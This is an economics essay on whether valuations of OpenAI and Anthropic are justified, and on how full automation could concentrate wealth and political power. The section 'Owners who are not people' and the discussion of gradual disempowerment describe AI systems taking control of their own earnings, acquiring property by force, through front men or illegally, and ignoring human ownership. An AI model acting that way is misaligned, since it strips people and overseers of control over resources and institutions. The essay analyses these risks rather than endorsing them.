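In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Andrew Peterson of the University of Poitiers asks how much OpenAI and Anthropic would have to sell to justify the prices investors put on them, which were $852 billion for OpenAI in March 2026 and $965 billion for Anthropic in May. This reverses the usual method of forecasting a company's sales to work out what it is worth.

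He starts from the sales pace that each company had announced, $24 billion a year for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic, and lets sales grow by a fixed percentage every year for ten years. The cash margin is the share of sales left over after all costs, taxes and investment. It starts from −10 percent, meaning that the companies spend more than they take in, and rises in a straight line to a mature level in year ten. After that, the cash grows by 2 percent a year for ever. With R for yearly revenue, m for the cash margin, r for the discount rate and g for the later growth rate,

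price = R₁m₁/(1+r) + R₂m₂/(1+r)² + … + R₁₀m₁₀/(1+r)¹⁰ + [R₁₀m₁₀(1+g)/(r − g)]/(1+r)¹⁰

The last term is the present value of all cash generated after year ten. Peterson then finds the sales growth that makes the right-hand side equal to the price. In his reference case, with a 15 percent discount rate and a mature margin of 25 percent, OpenAI needs sales of $1,321 billion in year ten, which would produce $330 billion of cash. The cash from later years is worth $2.59 trillion in year ten and $640 billion today. That is 75 percent of OpenAI's price, and the share for Anthropic is 74 percent.

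| Discount rate | Mature cash margin | OpenAI's sales in year ten | Anthropic's | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 25 percent | $1,321 billion | $1,469 billion | $2.79 trillion |
| 15 percent | 40 percent | $797 billion | $879 billion | $1.68 trillion |
| 10 percent | 25 percent | $571 billion | $638 billion | $1.21 trillion |
| 10 percent | 40 percent | $347 billion | $386 billion | $0.73 trillion |

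In the first row, OpenAI's sales must grow by 49 percent a year for a decade and Anthropic's by 41 percent. In the last row, the rates are 31 and 23 percent. The discount rate has a larger effect than the margin because so much of the value is far in the future.

Three quarters of the price therefore depends on what happens after 2036, and the calculation assumes that neither company ever loses its position. If the cash from those later years were worth half as much, the sales required in year ten would rise by about 63 percent. If cash shrank after year ten at Nordhaus's fading rate of 20 percent a year, instead of growing by 2 percent, the two companies would need combined sales of about $6.2 trillion in year ten, nearly 5 percent of current world output.

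The reference case assumes that OpenAI earns a small surplus over its first five years, but the early years may also be worse. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had privately projected a cash deficit of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. Including losses of that size raises OpenAI's requirement to $1.63 trillion.

However, the headline prices may overstate what investors thought the companies were worth. Investors in private funding rounds usually get shares with special protections, and a headline valuation multiplies the price of those shares by the total number of shares, as if common shares were worth just as much. *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* (Kurz, Stricker and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that headline valuations are on average about 48 percent above the fair value of common shares. Cutting the price by a quarter would lower the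 combined requirement to about $2.1 trillion.

Customers may not spend that much. Peterson imagines that the world spends $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036, including finished work. OpenAI and Anthropic would need 56 percent of that in the reference case and 15 percent in the most favourable one. The research firm Gartner expects about $1 trillion of such spending in 2026, though it defines the categories differently.

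OpenAI would earn only about $53 billion a year from 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats. The other $1.27 trillion of revenue in the reference case would have to come from customers who pay by use, mostly companies running AI inside their own products and operations.

### The accounts in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI are both now worth more than in Peterson's main calculation, and their latest results are very different. The Anthropic figures below come from its November 2 filing, as reported in The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. The OpenAI figures come from CNBC, via Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

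| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47 percent | About 50 percent |
| Operating result | −$0.57 billion | −$10.9 billion, before $2.6 billion of pay in shares |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion, but most of that is an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors could exchange for shares. The operating loss is a better measure of the business. Computing cost $9.86 billion, or 58 percent of revenue, up from 48 percent the quarter before, according to finanzen.at's *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026). Anthropic blamed the increase on $5 billion of capacity secured on short-term contracts, which cost far more than long ones.

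The larger worry is how much Anthropic has promised to spend. The filing listed about $895 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing, with $447.5 billion due before the end of 2030. That averages about $105 billion a year, while Anthropic's sales were running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October. If computing stayed at 58 percent of revenue, Anthropic would need about $180 billion of sales a year to pay for it. Reuters reported that the company had forecast $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, which would be enough. If customers spend less than forecast, Anthropic will still owe most of the money. Reuters reported that it must pay about 80 percent of the obligations counted by September regardless.

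Investors have accepted the risk, though their valuations have fluctuated. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion including staff share awards, and first traded at $111.50, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The shares fell as low as $73.85 within a week and closed at $111.78 on December 2, so the company's value ranged from roughly $1.3 trillion to $2 trillion within two weeks. OpenAI raised money that month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after seeking twice as much money at a $1.4 trillion valuation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*.

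At valuations of $1.25 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic, the reverse calculation implies that the two companies would need combined sales of about $5.1 trillion in year ten in the reference case and $1.3 trillion in the most favourable one. This somewhat overstates the sales Anthropic needs, because part of its valuation is cash. It held $132 billion at the end of September and raised about $107 billion more from its listing and the private share sale alongside it.

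### A dollar in every four thousand

Together, the two companies were worth about $3.3 trillion in early December, or 0.024 percent of Russell's $13.5 quadrillion. The prices in Peterson's main calculation add up to 0.013 percent.

A few ordinary assumptions close this seemingly absurd gap. Suppose Russell's extra $674 trillion a year has a 50 percent chance of arriving in twenty years, investors discount it at 15 percent, and AI developers keep Nordhaus's 2 percent. Their share is then worth $2.7 trillion today.

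Investors could also reach a similar price while expecting far less from AI. A technology that was certain to add $7 trillion a year, starting in five years, would be worth about $3.2 trillion to its developers if they kept 14 percent. Nobody can tell from share prices alone which of the two cases investors expect. Those prices also leave out what Google, Elon Musk's xAI, the Chinese developers and the chip makers expect to earn from the same technology.

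Forecasts of AI developers' profits can also be used to work out how much value their AI would have to create. In Peterson's reference case, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $700 billion of cash in year ten. If they kept 2 percent of the value they created, their AI would have to be worth about $35 trillion a year, more than a quarter of today's world output. If they kept 20 percent, it would have to be worth $3.5 trillion. Anyone who thinks the two companies are fairly priced must therefore believe either that AI will soon be enormously valuable or that its developers will keep a much larger share of the value than innovators usually have.

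### What holds prices down

In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, sixteen developers had models better than the original GPT-4, and several of them let anyone download the weights. The gaps at the top were small. In blind comparisons by users, the top-ranked model beat the second-ranked about 55 percent of the time and the fourth-ranked about 58 percent.

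Economists call it Bertrand competition when rivals this similar undercut each other until prices only cover running costs, as in the contract review. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to this point, since prices barely covered the cost of running the models and left nothing for building them. OpenAI's price for a given amount of text had fallen by 92 percent in under twenty months.

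A lead that disappears this quickly is worth much less than one that fades at Nordhaus's 20 percent a year. A developer that kept all the value of a new model at first, but lost half of its remaining share every year, would end up with about 9 percent of the total at a 5 percent discount rate.

Open-weight models limit what developers of closed models can charge, even when the open models are not the best. The weights are free, so any firm with suitable chips can sell access to them, and competition between those firms keeps the price near the cost of running the models. The developer of a closed model can then earn only what its extra quality is worth, like the $50 in the contract review. This limit is imperfect, because customers still need computers and technical staff to use an open model, and companies that release open models may stop once they catch up with the leaders.

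Customers also learn to spend less for the same result by sending easy questions to cheaper models and reusing earlier computations. Peterson calculated that on one popular service for programmers, run by Vercel, the volume of text passing through OpenAI's models nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but its value at list prices rose only about 15 percent. Users of such a service are probably unusually willing to switch, so customers in the market as a whole may switch less readily.

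Large customers have some bargaining power. In 2025, two customers each supplied 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and many big ones had no long-term contract. Some may also build their own models, as the robot maker Figure did when it dropped OpenAI in 2025. So far there is little sign of customers using this power. By September 2026, about 250 customers had each spent at least $10 million with Anthropic over the past year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. That growth probably hides their bargaining power for now, because a customer whose needs are growing ninefold cares more about getting enough capacity than about getting a discount. That may change when growth slows.

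### What could let developers keep more

Bertrand competition cannot last if building a model is expensive, because developers run out of money. Suppose five equally good developers each spend $20 billion a year on new models and competition pushes prices down to running costs. Each loses $20 billion a year. If three give up, the remaining two have less reason to undercut each other. If each then charges enough to make $30 billion a year above its running costs, it has $10 billion a year left after paying for new models.

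Korinek and Vipra argue that training a frontier model costs a great deal while each extra answer costs little, so the firm with the most customers has the lowest average cost. One model can also edit text, check computer code and plan holidays, so its training cost can be spread over many industries. They report that spending on computing for leading models had grown by a factor of 3.09 a year, which they thought might lead to models costing a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. At that rate, the $130 million estimated for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 becomes about $350 billion in 2030 and passes $1 trillion a year later. They note that no sector can outgrow the rest of the economy for ever, so this growth must eventually slow.

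High costs keep out small newcomers but not rich ones. Elon Musk's company xAI reached third place in the rankings within 17 months of its founding. The threat of another entry like this limits what the remaining developers can charge.

Scarce computing power also protects developers that have already secured it. In 2025 OpenAI had sales of a little over $20 billion with about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity, or roughly $10.5 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the sales of $1.32 trillion in the reference case would need around 125 gigawatts. Peterson calculates that OpenAI will have about 9.6 gigawatts at the end of 2028 if its partners finish their planned sites on time. A developer that signed long contracts early can sell scarce capacity at a high price, but one that needs more at short notice loses that gain to its suppliers, as Anthropic did with its $5 billion of short-term capacity.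 Chip makers and cloud companies can profit in either case. Six of them, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, also bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the listing.

AI that improves AI might end the pattern of leads that disappear within a year or two. A developer can charge for the gap between the best model and the next best, and a small gap could widen if the best model speeds up research on its successor. In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's own code. But rivals use AI in the same way, and if it lowers research costs for the leader, it may lower them for imitators too. Faster progress would raise profits only if one developer had an advantage the others could not buy, such as much more computing power.

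Developers can also sell results instead of access. A company that supplies the model behind a successful drug might earn only usage fees, or it might negotiate a royalty on every dose. OpenAI's finance chief has proposed licences and payments by outcome. OpenAI also owns stakes in businesses that use its models, including a majority stake in a firm that installs AI for other companies, and Anthropic has bought a biotechnology company. The details of these arrangements are mostly secret. OpenAI's GPT-5 helped the laboratory company Ginkgo cut the cost of making a protein by 40 percent, and Ginkgo now sells a product based on that work, but neither company has said whether OpenAI gets a share.

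Accenture, one of the world's largest consulting firms, generated $10.9 billion of cash in its 2025 financial year. In the reference case, OpenAI would need about 30 times that much every year and Anthropic about 34 times. Service work is also less profitable than software. Accenture turned about 16 percent of its revenue into cash, compared with 35 percent at the software company ServiceNow. A developer that does the whole job therefore receives a larger share of the customer's spending but keeps a smaller percentage of that revenue as cash.

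Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's work, says that AI firms will face growing incentives to merge with suppliers of chips and data and with companies that sell AI products to consumers. Such mergers would follow Teece's advice that an inventor whose product is easy to copy should own the scarce asset before someone else does.

Human-level AI would change which assets are scarce. Korinek and Vipra note that if a model could do any work that people do, its market would be the entire economy. EMI lost the CT scanner business because it lacked trained service staff and salespeople. A developer with human-level AI could have as many of these workers as its computers could run, but it could not copy land, power stations, chip factories or a government's permission to sell a drug. Teece's argument implies that if several developers reached human-level AI at about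 the same time, much of the profit would go to whoever owned the assets that AI could not copy.

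## Who would own the world's production after full automation

Ownership of the things AI cannot copy would matter even more after full automation, because people who own little would no longer receive much of the world's income through wages. Trammell, the economist who reviewed growth theory with Korinek, and Patel, a podcast host, argue in their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* that a small group would eventually own nearly everything. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next. They think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

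Their argument needs these premises:

- So far, capital and labour have been gross complements, so piling up machines has raised wages and lowered the return on each machine.
- Full automation turns them into gross substitutes.
- The capital share of income then rises towards 100 percent.
- People who save more, or earn higher returns, see their wealth grow faster than everyone else's.
- No war, spending spree or strong redistribution interrupts the process.

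If all of this holds, inequality grows without limit, and nearly everything ends up belonging to the most patient of those who were richest at the time of the transition, or to their heirs. Trammell and Patel do not predict when the transition will happen.

### Ten times as many machines

Suppose capital earns a third of income and labour two-thirds, the workforce stays the same size, and firms keep adding machines. With K for the amount of capital as a multiple of today's, and ρ for the substitution parameter from the growth models,

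capital share = K^ρ ÷ (K^ρ + 2)

| How well machines replace people | Capital share, 10 times the capital | Wages | Capital share, 1,000 times the capital | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity 0.6) | 10 percent | 2.1 times today's | 0.5 percent | 2.7 times today's |
| Well (elasticity 2) | 61 percent | 1.7 times | 94 percent | 11 times |
| Perfectly | 83 percent | Unchanged | 99.8 percent | Unchanged |

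If machines are poor substitutes for workers, their owners end up with ten times as many machines but less than half their old income. A worker can only use so many tools, so the extra machines earn little and workers become the scarce input. The rich then cannot take an ever-larger share of income by saving more, because their saving raises everyone else's wages. If machines are good substitutes, the extra ones stay useful and the owners' share keeps rising.

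Wages don't fall in any row, and in the middle one they rise elevenfold while labour's share drops to 6 percent. Trammell and Patel allow that people may still work after full automation and that their pay may be very high.

The historical evidence mostly favours them over Piketty. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is a poor substitute for labour, at least in the United States. Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors also mostly look for ways to save labour, which makes sense if labour is the scarce input. Their inventions let each worker use more machines, which is why the capital share has stayed between 20 and 40 percent in rich countries instead of collapsing as in the top row. The share recently reached 44 percent in American business outside farming.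 That could be an early sign of machines replacing people, but higher profit margins would also raise the share.

The claim that full automation will make labour and capital gross substitutes is easier to dispute. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) considers what happens if even a fraction of essential tasks still needs people. In that case, all labour moves to those tasks, people become scarce there, and AI's share of income rises for a while before falling towards zero. Capital's share of income settles below 100 percent.

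The remaining human tasks might be care, company and live performance. If workers always received 20 percent of all income for services that only people can provide, the labour share could not fall below 20 percent. Supervision might also remain a human task. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that once intelligence is cheap, the scarce input is human time spent checking that an AI agent did the right thing.

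Trammell and Patel reply that rising wages are a reason to build machines that replace workers, because if a machine can do a job at some price and wages keep growing, the machine eventually becomes worth buying. This seems right for supervision, at least once people trust machines to check other machines. It is less convincing where the buyer is paying for a human being, as at a football match. Their argument requires only a weak form of automation, in which buyers do not shift their spending rapidly towards the human version as the machine version becomes plentiful. Whether very rich people would do that depends on their tastes, which growth theory does little to predict.

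### From a third of the wealth to nine-tenths

Take a group that owns a third of all wealth, while everyone else owns two-thirds. The ratio between them is 1 to 2. To own 90 percent, the group needs a ratio of 9 to 1, which is 18 times as high. If its wealth grows faster than everyone else's by a constant gap, compounding continuously,

years needed = ln 18 ÷ gap = 2.89 ÷ gap

The group owns 90 percent after about 145 years if the gap is 2 percentage points a year, and after about 29 years if it is 10 points.

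A small difference in saving rates can produce either gap. When all income comes from capital, a household's wealth grows at the rate of return times the share of income it saves. Suppose the group saves 90 percent of its income and everyone else saves 80 percent.

| Yearly return on capital | Gap in growth | Years to go from a third to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.5 points | 578 |
| 20 percent | 2 points | 145 |
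| 100 percent | 10 points | 29 |

Faster growth therefore speeds up concentration, even if nobody's habits change. But in every row, the other group's wealth grows about eleven billion-fold before its share falls to a tenth, which no economy on Earth could achieve. If growth stopped when everyone else was 5,000 times richer, the thrifty group would own 59 percent, and its share would rise further only if other people sold it their assets.

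The result is very different when saving habits differ more. If the group saves 90 percent and everyone else saves 40 percent, it reaches nine-tenths by the time other people are ten times richer. So "without limit" holds only if growth is unlimited or behaviour differs greatly. Trammell and Patel give reasons to expect the second. The rich have historically saved more than the poor, and some of the best investments have been open only to them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now. Small investors are wary of companies whose value lies in secret technology they cannot inspect, so those companies raise money from large investors who can.

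Attitudes to risk also affect who ends up owning the most. An investment that doubles in a good year and loses 60 percent in a bad one, with both equally likely, gains 20 percent a year on average. But someone who puts everything into it has 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 times their money after one good year and one bad one, and will be nearly broke within a few decades. Someone who puts in a third of their money each year has 1.33 × 0.8 = 1.07 times their money after the same two years. According to a formula called the Kelly rule, investing a third here makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If everyone saves equally and has the same opportunities, people who invest roughly by this rule end up owning almost everything, given enough time.

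In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers the opposite case, in which everyone has an equally good AI adviser and earns the same return, so the distribution of wealth freezes instead of spreading out. Very fast growth could still turn small choices into large differences. In his example, people receive $50,000 a year from the state and investments multiply a thousandfold in a year. A year later, someone who invested half the payment has $25 million, and anyone born after the boom starts hopelessly behind.

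Large fortunes have often broken up because their owners had many children. Splitting a fortune among four heirs every thirty years takes about 4.6 points a year off the growth of each heir's share, which more than cancels a 2-point growth advantage but not a 10-point one. Fortunes have also faded because heirs spent them and because founders of new companies overtook them. Trammell and Patel expect both to happen less. Family trusts can already stop heirs from spending the capital, though an heir who did squander a fortune could never earn it back. When software does the work of entrepreneurs, the gains from a new company go to whoever owned the software.

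### What becomes scarce next

Trammell and Patel doubt that income would flow instead to the owners of land, energy and minerals, though robots still need these. They put the natural-resource share of world income at about 5 percent, much lower than in the distant past, and expect it to stay low for a long time.

The share of income going to natural resources could rise sooner than they suggest. Suppose machines replace natural resources as poorly as they replace people in the top row of the first table. Resources that earn 5 percent of income today would earn 20 percent with ten times as many machines, and 53 percent with a hundred times as many. The arithmetic is the same as for the rise in wages, but landowners gain instead of workers. Nobody knows the right elasticity, and inventions that save energy or ore would hold the share down. Either way, the objection concerns who gets rich and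 gives no reason to expect the gains to be widely shared.

Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but they may protect their owners less than land would. The median American house costs $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of what the homeowner has paid for is therefore a building and a place near other people, neither of which helps to make robots. Alexander expects land on Earth and authentic old objects to soar in value because nobody can make more of them. A famous beach would probably gain more value than a suburb of Kansas City.

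AI software might not stay scarce for long either. In the model by Growiec and colleagues, copies of a program can run on any suitable chip, so once AI can do everything, the supply of chips and robots limits output and their owners collect the income. Software's share of income may rise sharply at first but then falls towards zero. If that is right, shares in a company that develops models would be most valuable early on, and the owners of data centres and robot factories would earn more in the long run. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about Nvidia, which designs chips, because design is intellectual work that a superintelligence could do.

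### Owners who are not people

Trammell and Patel assume, without arguing for it, that people survive full automation and keep making sensible decisions about their wealth. They also assume that courts keep enforcing property rights, however unequal ownership becomes. States have often seized the property of groups that were rich but weak, and people who neither work nor fight would be in that position. The compounding examples above don't hold if a government or an AI system can cancel the owners' property rights.

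AI systems could also become owners. Growiec and colleagues describe a "dual" economy in which AI systems come to control their own earnings. Company managers might hand over that control willingly, because they would otherwise lose customers to rivals that let AI make faster decisions. An AI might also take control by force. It could hold property as a legal person, through human front men or illegally. As long as AI systems respect human property, both they and people accumulate capital, but people's share shrinks towards zero.

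Suppose AI systems start with 1 percent of the world's capital and reinvest all their income, while people save 40 percent of theirs. At a return of 20 percent, the compounding formula implies that AI systems would own 90 percent after about 57 years. People would still be about 93 times richer than at the start, so owning a much smaller share of the world's wealth need not make anyone poor. Growiec and colleagues add that inequality among humans might even fall, since the human economy would be small and fairly stagnant compared with the AI economy.

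They also say the arrangement may not last, because the two economies would share one planet and could come into conflict over energy, land and minerals, and because a sufficiently capable AI might ignore human ownership. A reader commenting under the essay predicts that rapid change will create new kinds of assets, that AI systems will understand them before people do, and that ordinary trading will then reduce the human share of capital to roughly zero. Trammell and Patel's scenario, in which AI advisers serve every investor faithfully, therefore depends on AI remaining a tool that its owners control.

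### A simulated economy

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models 2,000 households over 600 periods as machines take over most of their work. Some households are persistently better investors than others, as in real life. Without taxes, the richest 1 percent end up with about 24 percent of the wealth. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything, settles at about 0.63.

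That is lower than the 0.75 that Trammell and Patel give for American wealth today, and it does not keep rising. Wossnig's assumptions explain why. Machines and workers stay gross complements within each kind of work, with an elasticity of 0.6, and people never lose their last few tasks, so wage earners keep buying shares. In each period, 2 percent of households die and newcomers with little wealth replace them. The simulated economy stops just short of full automation, so the simulation cannot show whether inequality would grow without limit beyond that point.

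In Wossnig's simulation, the concentration of wealth depends heavily on how much returns differ between households. If the typical difference in yearly returns is 3 percentage points instead of 5, the top 1 percent hold about 12 percent of the wealth. If it is 7 points, they hold about 39 percent. A yearly wealth tax of 2 percent cuts the Gini coefficient to about 0.15, while an income tax that pays for a basic income leaves it at 0.58. Wossnig treats the wealth tax's effect as an upper limit, because the simulated state takes over shares with almost none of the losses and disputes that a real tax would cause.

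The simulation also compares a country that owns its AI with one that imports it. The importer, with Britain as the example, pays a foreign company about an eighth of its output in licence fees. The foreign owners use this money to buy shares and end up with about 70 percent of the country's capital. If the fees grew with automation to between a quarter and half of output, foreigners would own nearly everything. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality among the importing country's people is the same whether foreigners or AI systems collect the money.

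### Who owns the shares now

If wealth compounds, its starting distribution matters a great deal. Trammell and Patel give the ownership of listed American shares in 2023. I calculated the last column, which shows what each person would receive if the United States produced $100,000 per person, roughly today's level, and paid all of it out as dividends.

| Households, by wealth | Part of all listed shares they own | Yearly income per person |
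|---|---|---|
| Richest 1 percent | 54 percent | $5,400,000 |
| Next 9 percent | 39 percent | $433,000 |
| Next 40 percent | 6 percent | $15,000 |
| Poorest 50 percent | 1 percent | $2,000 |

If output then rose tenfold, the average person in the poorest half would receive $20,000 a year, a fifth of current output per person. The calculation counts only shares, leaving out taxes, government payments and every other kind of wealth. Even so, about 42 percent of Americans owned no shares in 2022, and about a quarter had no net wealth.

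The Gini coefficient for share ownership is above 0.9. For income before redistribution it is 0.42 in the United States, and the highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini might settle around 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return and paid the same tax rate.

Countries also start with unequal amounts of capital. Poor countries have been catching up because they had plenty of underused labour, and foreign machines made it more productive. If machines no longer need workers, that advantage disappears, and a country's income per person stays roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Owning natural resources would help only a little if they earned 5 percent of income, and foreigners already own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

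Access to AI companies has widened since Trammell and Patel complained that the sultan of Oman could invest in Elon Musk's xAI but an American's retirement account could not. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, listed its shares in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports an estimate that index funds, which hold many ordinary people's savings, would buy up to 30 percent of the shares Anthropic offered by the end of the year. The offering was only about 7 percent of the company, so the funds would own up to about 2 percent of it. Private investors had already valued Anthropic at nearly a trillion dollars before the listing, so the public missed that part of the rise.

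### Votes without shares

Ownership of AI companies is concentrated, and control is even more so. Anthropic's seven co-founders together own about 10 percent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price. Founder LLC, an entity they alone run, holds one special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters but no claim on profits. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder also has 1.6 percent of the votes through ordinary shares, so together the seven can cast about 61 percent.

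Founder LLC decides by majority, so any four members can direct its vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. Four people who own perhaps 6 percent of the company could outvote everyone else on those matters.

They cannot choose most of the board. A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which should have five independent trustees, holds another special share and elects four of the seven directors. The trust has no financial stake through that share either. Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the listing price, according to The Tech Portal, but the share class that Anthropic created mainly for such partners has no ordinary vote.

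Under the plan described in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have gone and their special share has disappeared. This will make it harder for a new owner to replace the board quickly. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. If they keep the pledge, most of the income from their stake will go to charities, but the founders will keep their votes.

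The board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation already controls the business and kept that control under an October 2025 agreement with regulators, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The foundation owned 26 percent of the company in March 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), slightly less than the 27 percent Microsoft held the previous October. In a funding round completed by April 2026, Amazon committed $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*. At that round's valuation of $852 billion, Amazon's money would buy about 6 percent of the company, and Nvidia's and SoftBank's about 3.5 percent each.

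Trammell and Patel expect charitable foundations to own more and more of the world, because a foundation that spends slowly can last indefinitely and doesn't divide its wealth among heirs. The OpenAI Foundation has spent slowly so far. It held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights at the end of 2025 and made about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.025 percent of those holdings (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion over the following year, which is still well under 1 percent.

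Control of some other AI companies rests largely with one or two people. SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Musk's hands, according to The Straits Times. The founders of Alphabet and Meta own only a small part of their companies but control them through shares with ten votes each. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon give every ordinary share one vote, so the big funds that invest savers' money have more influence there.

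### Could one country outgrow the rest?

If chips and robots eventually earn most of the income, it matters where they are as well as who owns them. Epoch AI compiled data on about 500 large AI computing clusters in 2025. The United States had about 75 percent of the clusters' combined performance and China had about 15 percent. Companies owned about 80 percent of the combined performance, up from 40 percent in 2019, and governments and universities owned most of the rest. These shares are rough because the data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total performance.

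The companies that train the best models do not necessarily own the hardware. Anthropic, for example, has computing commitments with partners such as Amazon and Google, and if Growiec and colleagues are right about hardware, those partners may be in the better position in the long term.

Today a country's population limits the size of its economy, which is why tax havens stay small however much money they attract. Full automation would remove this limit, because a country could add robots as fast as investors would pay for them. Trammell and Patel, citing Davidson (2025), argue that the country that attracted the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined. It could then threaten economic or military retaliation against anyone who tried to impose sanctions on it.

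The United States produces about $33 trillion of the world's $128 trillion in annual output, or roughly a quarter. Suppose its growth suddenly accelerates while the rest of the world continues to grow at 3 percent a year.

| American growth | Years until it produces more than everyone else combined |
|---|---|
| 10 percent a year | 16 |
| 30 percent a year | 4.6 |
| 100 percent a year | 1.6 |

At prices adjusted for what money buys in each country, the American share falls to about 15 percent and the middle figure rises to 7.6 years. A country with only 1 percent of world output could do it too, in about 20 years, if it grew by 30 percent a year.

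The American share of world output would depend on how long the rest of the world kept growing at 3 percent a year. If other countries began growing just as fast a year after the United States reached 30 percent growth, the American share would stop at about 30 percent. Leads in AI models have been short, but chip factories and power stations take longer to copy, and a leading country could refuse to export the machines that others would need to catch up.

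Trammell and Patel think that robot factories could go almost anywhere once they no longer need skilled workers nearby. American companies already build data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. A leading country might therefore build wherever energy and land were cheap, which would spread its boom abroad and make world output less lopsided than the table suggests. Ownership might be no less lopsided, though. In Wossnig's simulation, the factories and robots are in the importing country, but foreigners come to own about 70 percent of its capital.

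## From ownership to political power

A country full of foreign-owned robot factories would send much of its income abroad. Its people might also lose influence over their government, because governments have tended to listen to people whose work and taxes they depend on. Full automation would end that dependence even in the countries whose citizens own the factories. Several writers argue that democracy might not survive this change.

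Their argument has four premises:

- Governments and elites have shared power partly because they needed ordinary people's work, taxes and military service.
- Full automation, extended to soldiers and police, ends that need.
- Rights that no longer rest on need can wear away.
- People who own the machines can turn their wealth into political influence.

If all four are true, most people could lose any real say in government even if nobody repealed their right to vote.

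### Why the powerful have needed everyone else

*Forging a New AGI Social Contract* describes the modern social contract as a bargain in which citizens contribute labour and taxes in return for protection and economic security. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, suggest that the Industrial Revolution helped to produce this bargain. Employers needed skilled, literate workers and gathered them in cities, and being literate and living close together made it easier for those workers to organise strikes. According to Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, fear also played a part, as governments built pensions, state schools and unemployment insurance to stave off socialist revolutions.

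Ordinary people have had political leverage because they could stop working or rebel. If machines do all the civilian work, strikes are no longer a threat, but revolt remains one until machines can also do the work of soldiers and police. A government that relies on human soldiers still has to keep them and their families reasonably content.

Rudolf Laine and Luke Drago call the loss of this leverage "the intelligence curse". Their essay series, *The Intelligence Curse*, starts with company perks such as free laundry, which employers offer to keep good employees from leaving. Governments have a similar financial motive for building schools, since educated people earn more and pay more tax. Suppose educating a child costs $180,000 and raises the child's lifetime earnings by $600,000 in present value. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the government gets its $180,000 back. If AI cuts the gain in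 earnings to $60,000, the government gets back only $18,000.

That calculation describes officials who care only about revenue, but voters want schools for other reasons. Laine and Drago draw a comparison with rentier states, which get most of their income from natural resources and so depend less on what their people produce. Their examples are Venezuela, Saudi Arabia, Norway and Oman, which treat their citizens very differently.

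*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, describes a less deliberate process. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on people as workers, consumers, voters and civil servants. As AI replaces people in these roles, the pressure that kept institutions roughly in line with human wishes weakens. Competition alone can push managers to let AI decide, so nobody has to plan this. Eventually, even the owners and ministers may have little control.

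Carvalho presents his version as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. Competing governments give AI companies a separate, more lenient set of laws. This advantage lets the companies absorb large parts of energy, logistics and other industries, and security agencies then become their partners. Such a company could withdraw essential software and disrupt a whole country as a national strike does. Once elites no longer need an educated population, they have a reason to undo twentieth-century reforms and no reason to support a basic income. Carvalho also fears that people would stop learning difficult skills if machines always did better, so human productivity would collapse. Total output might then shrink, rather than rise as it does in the growth models discussed earlier.

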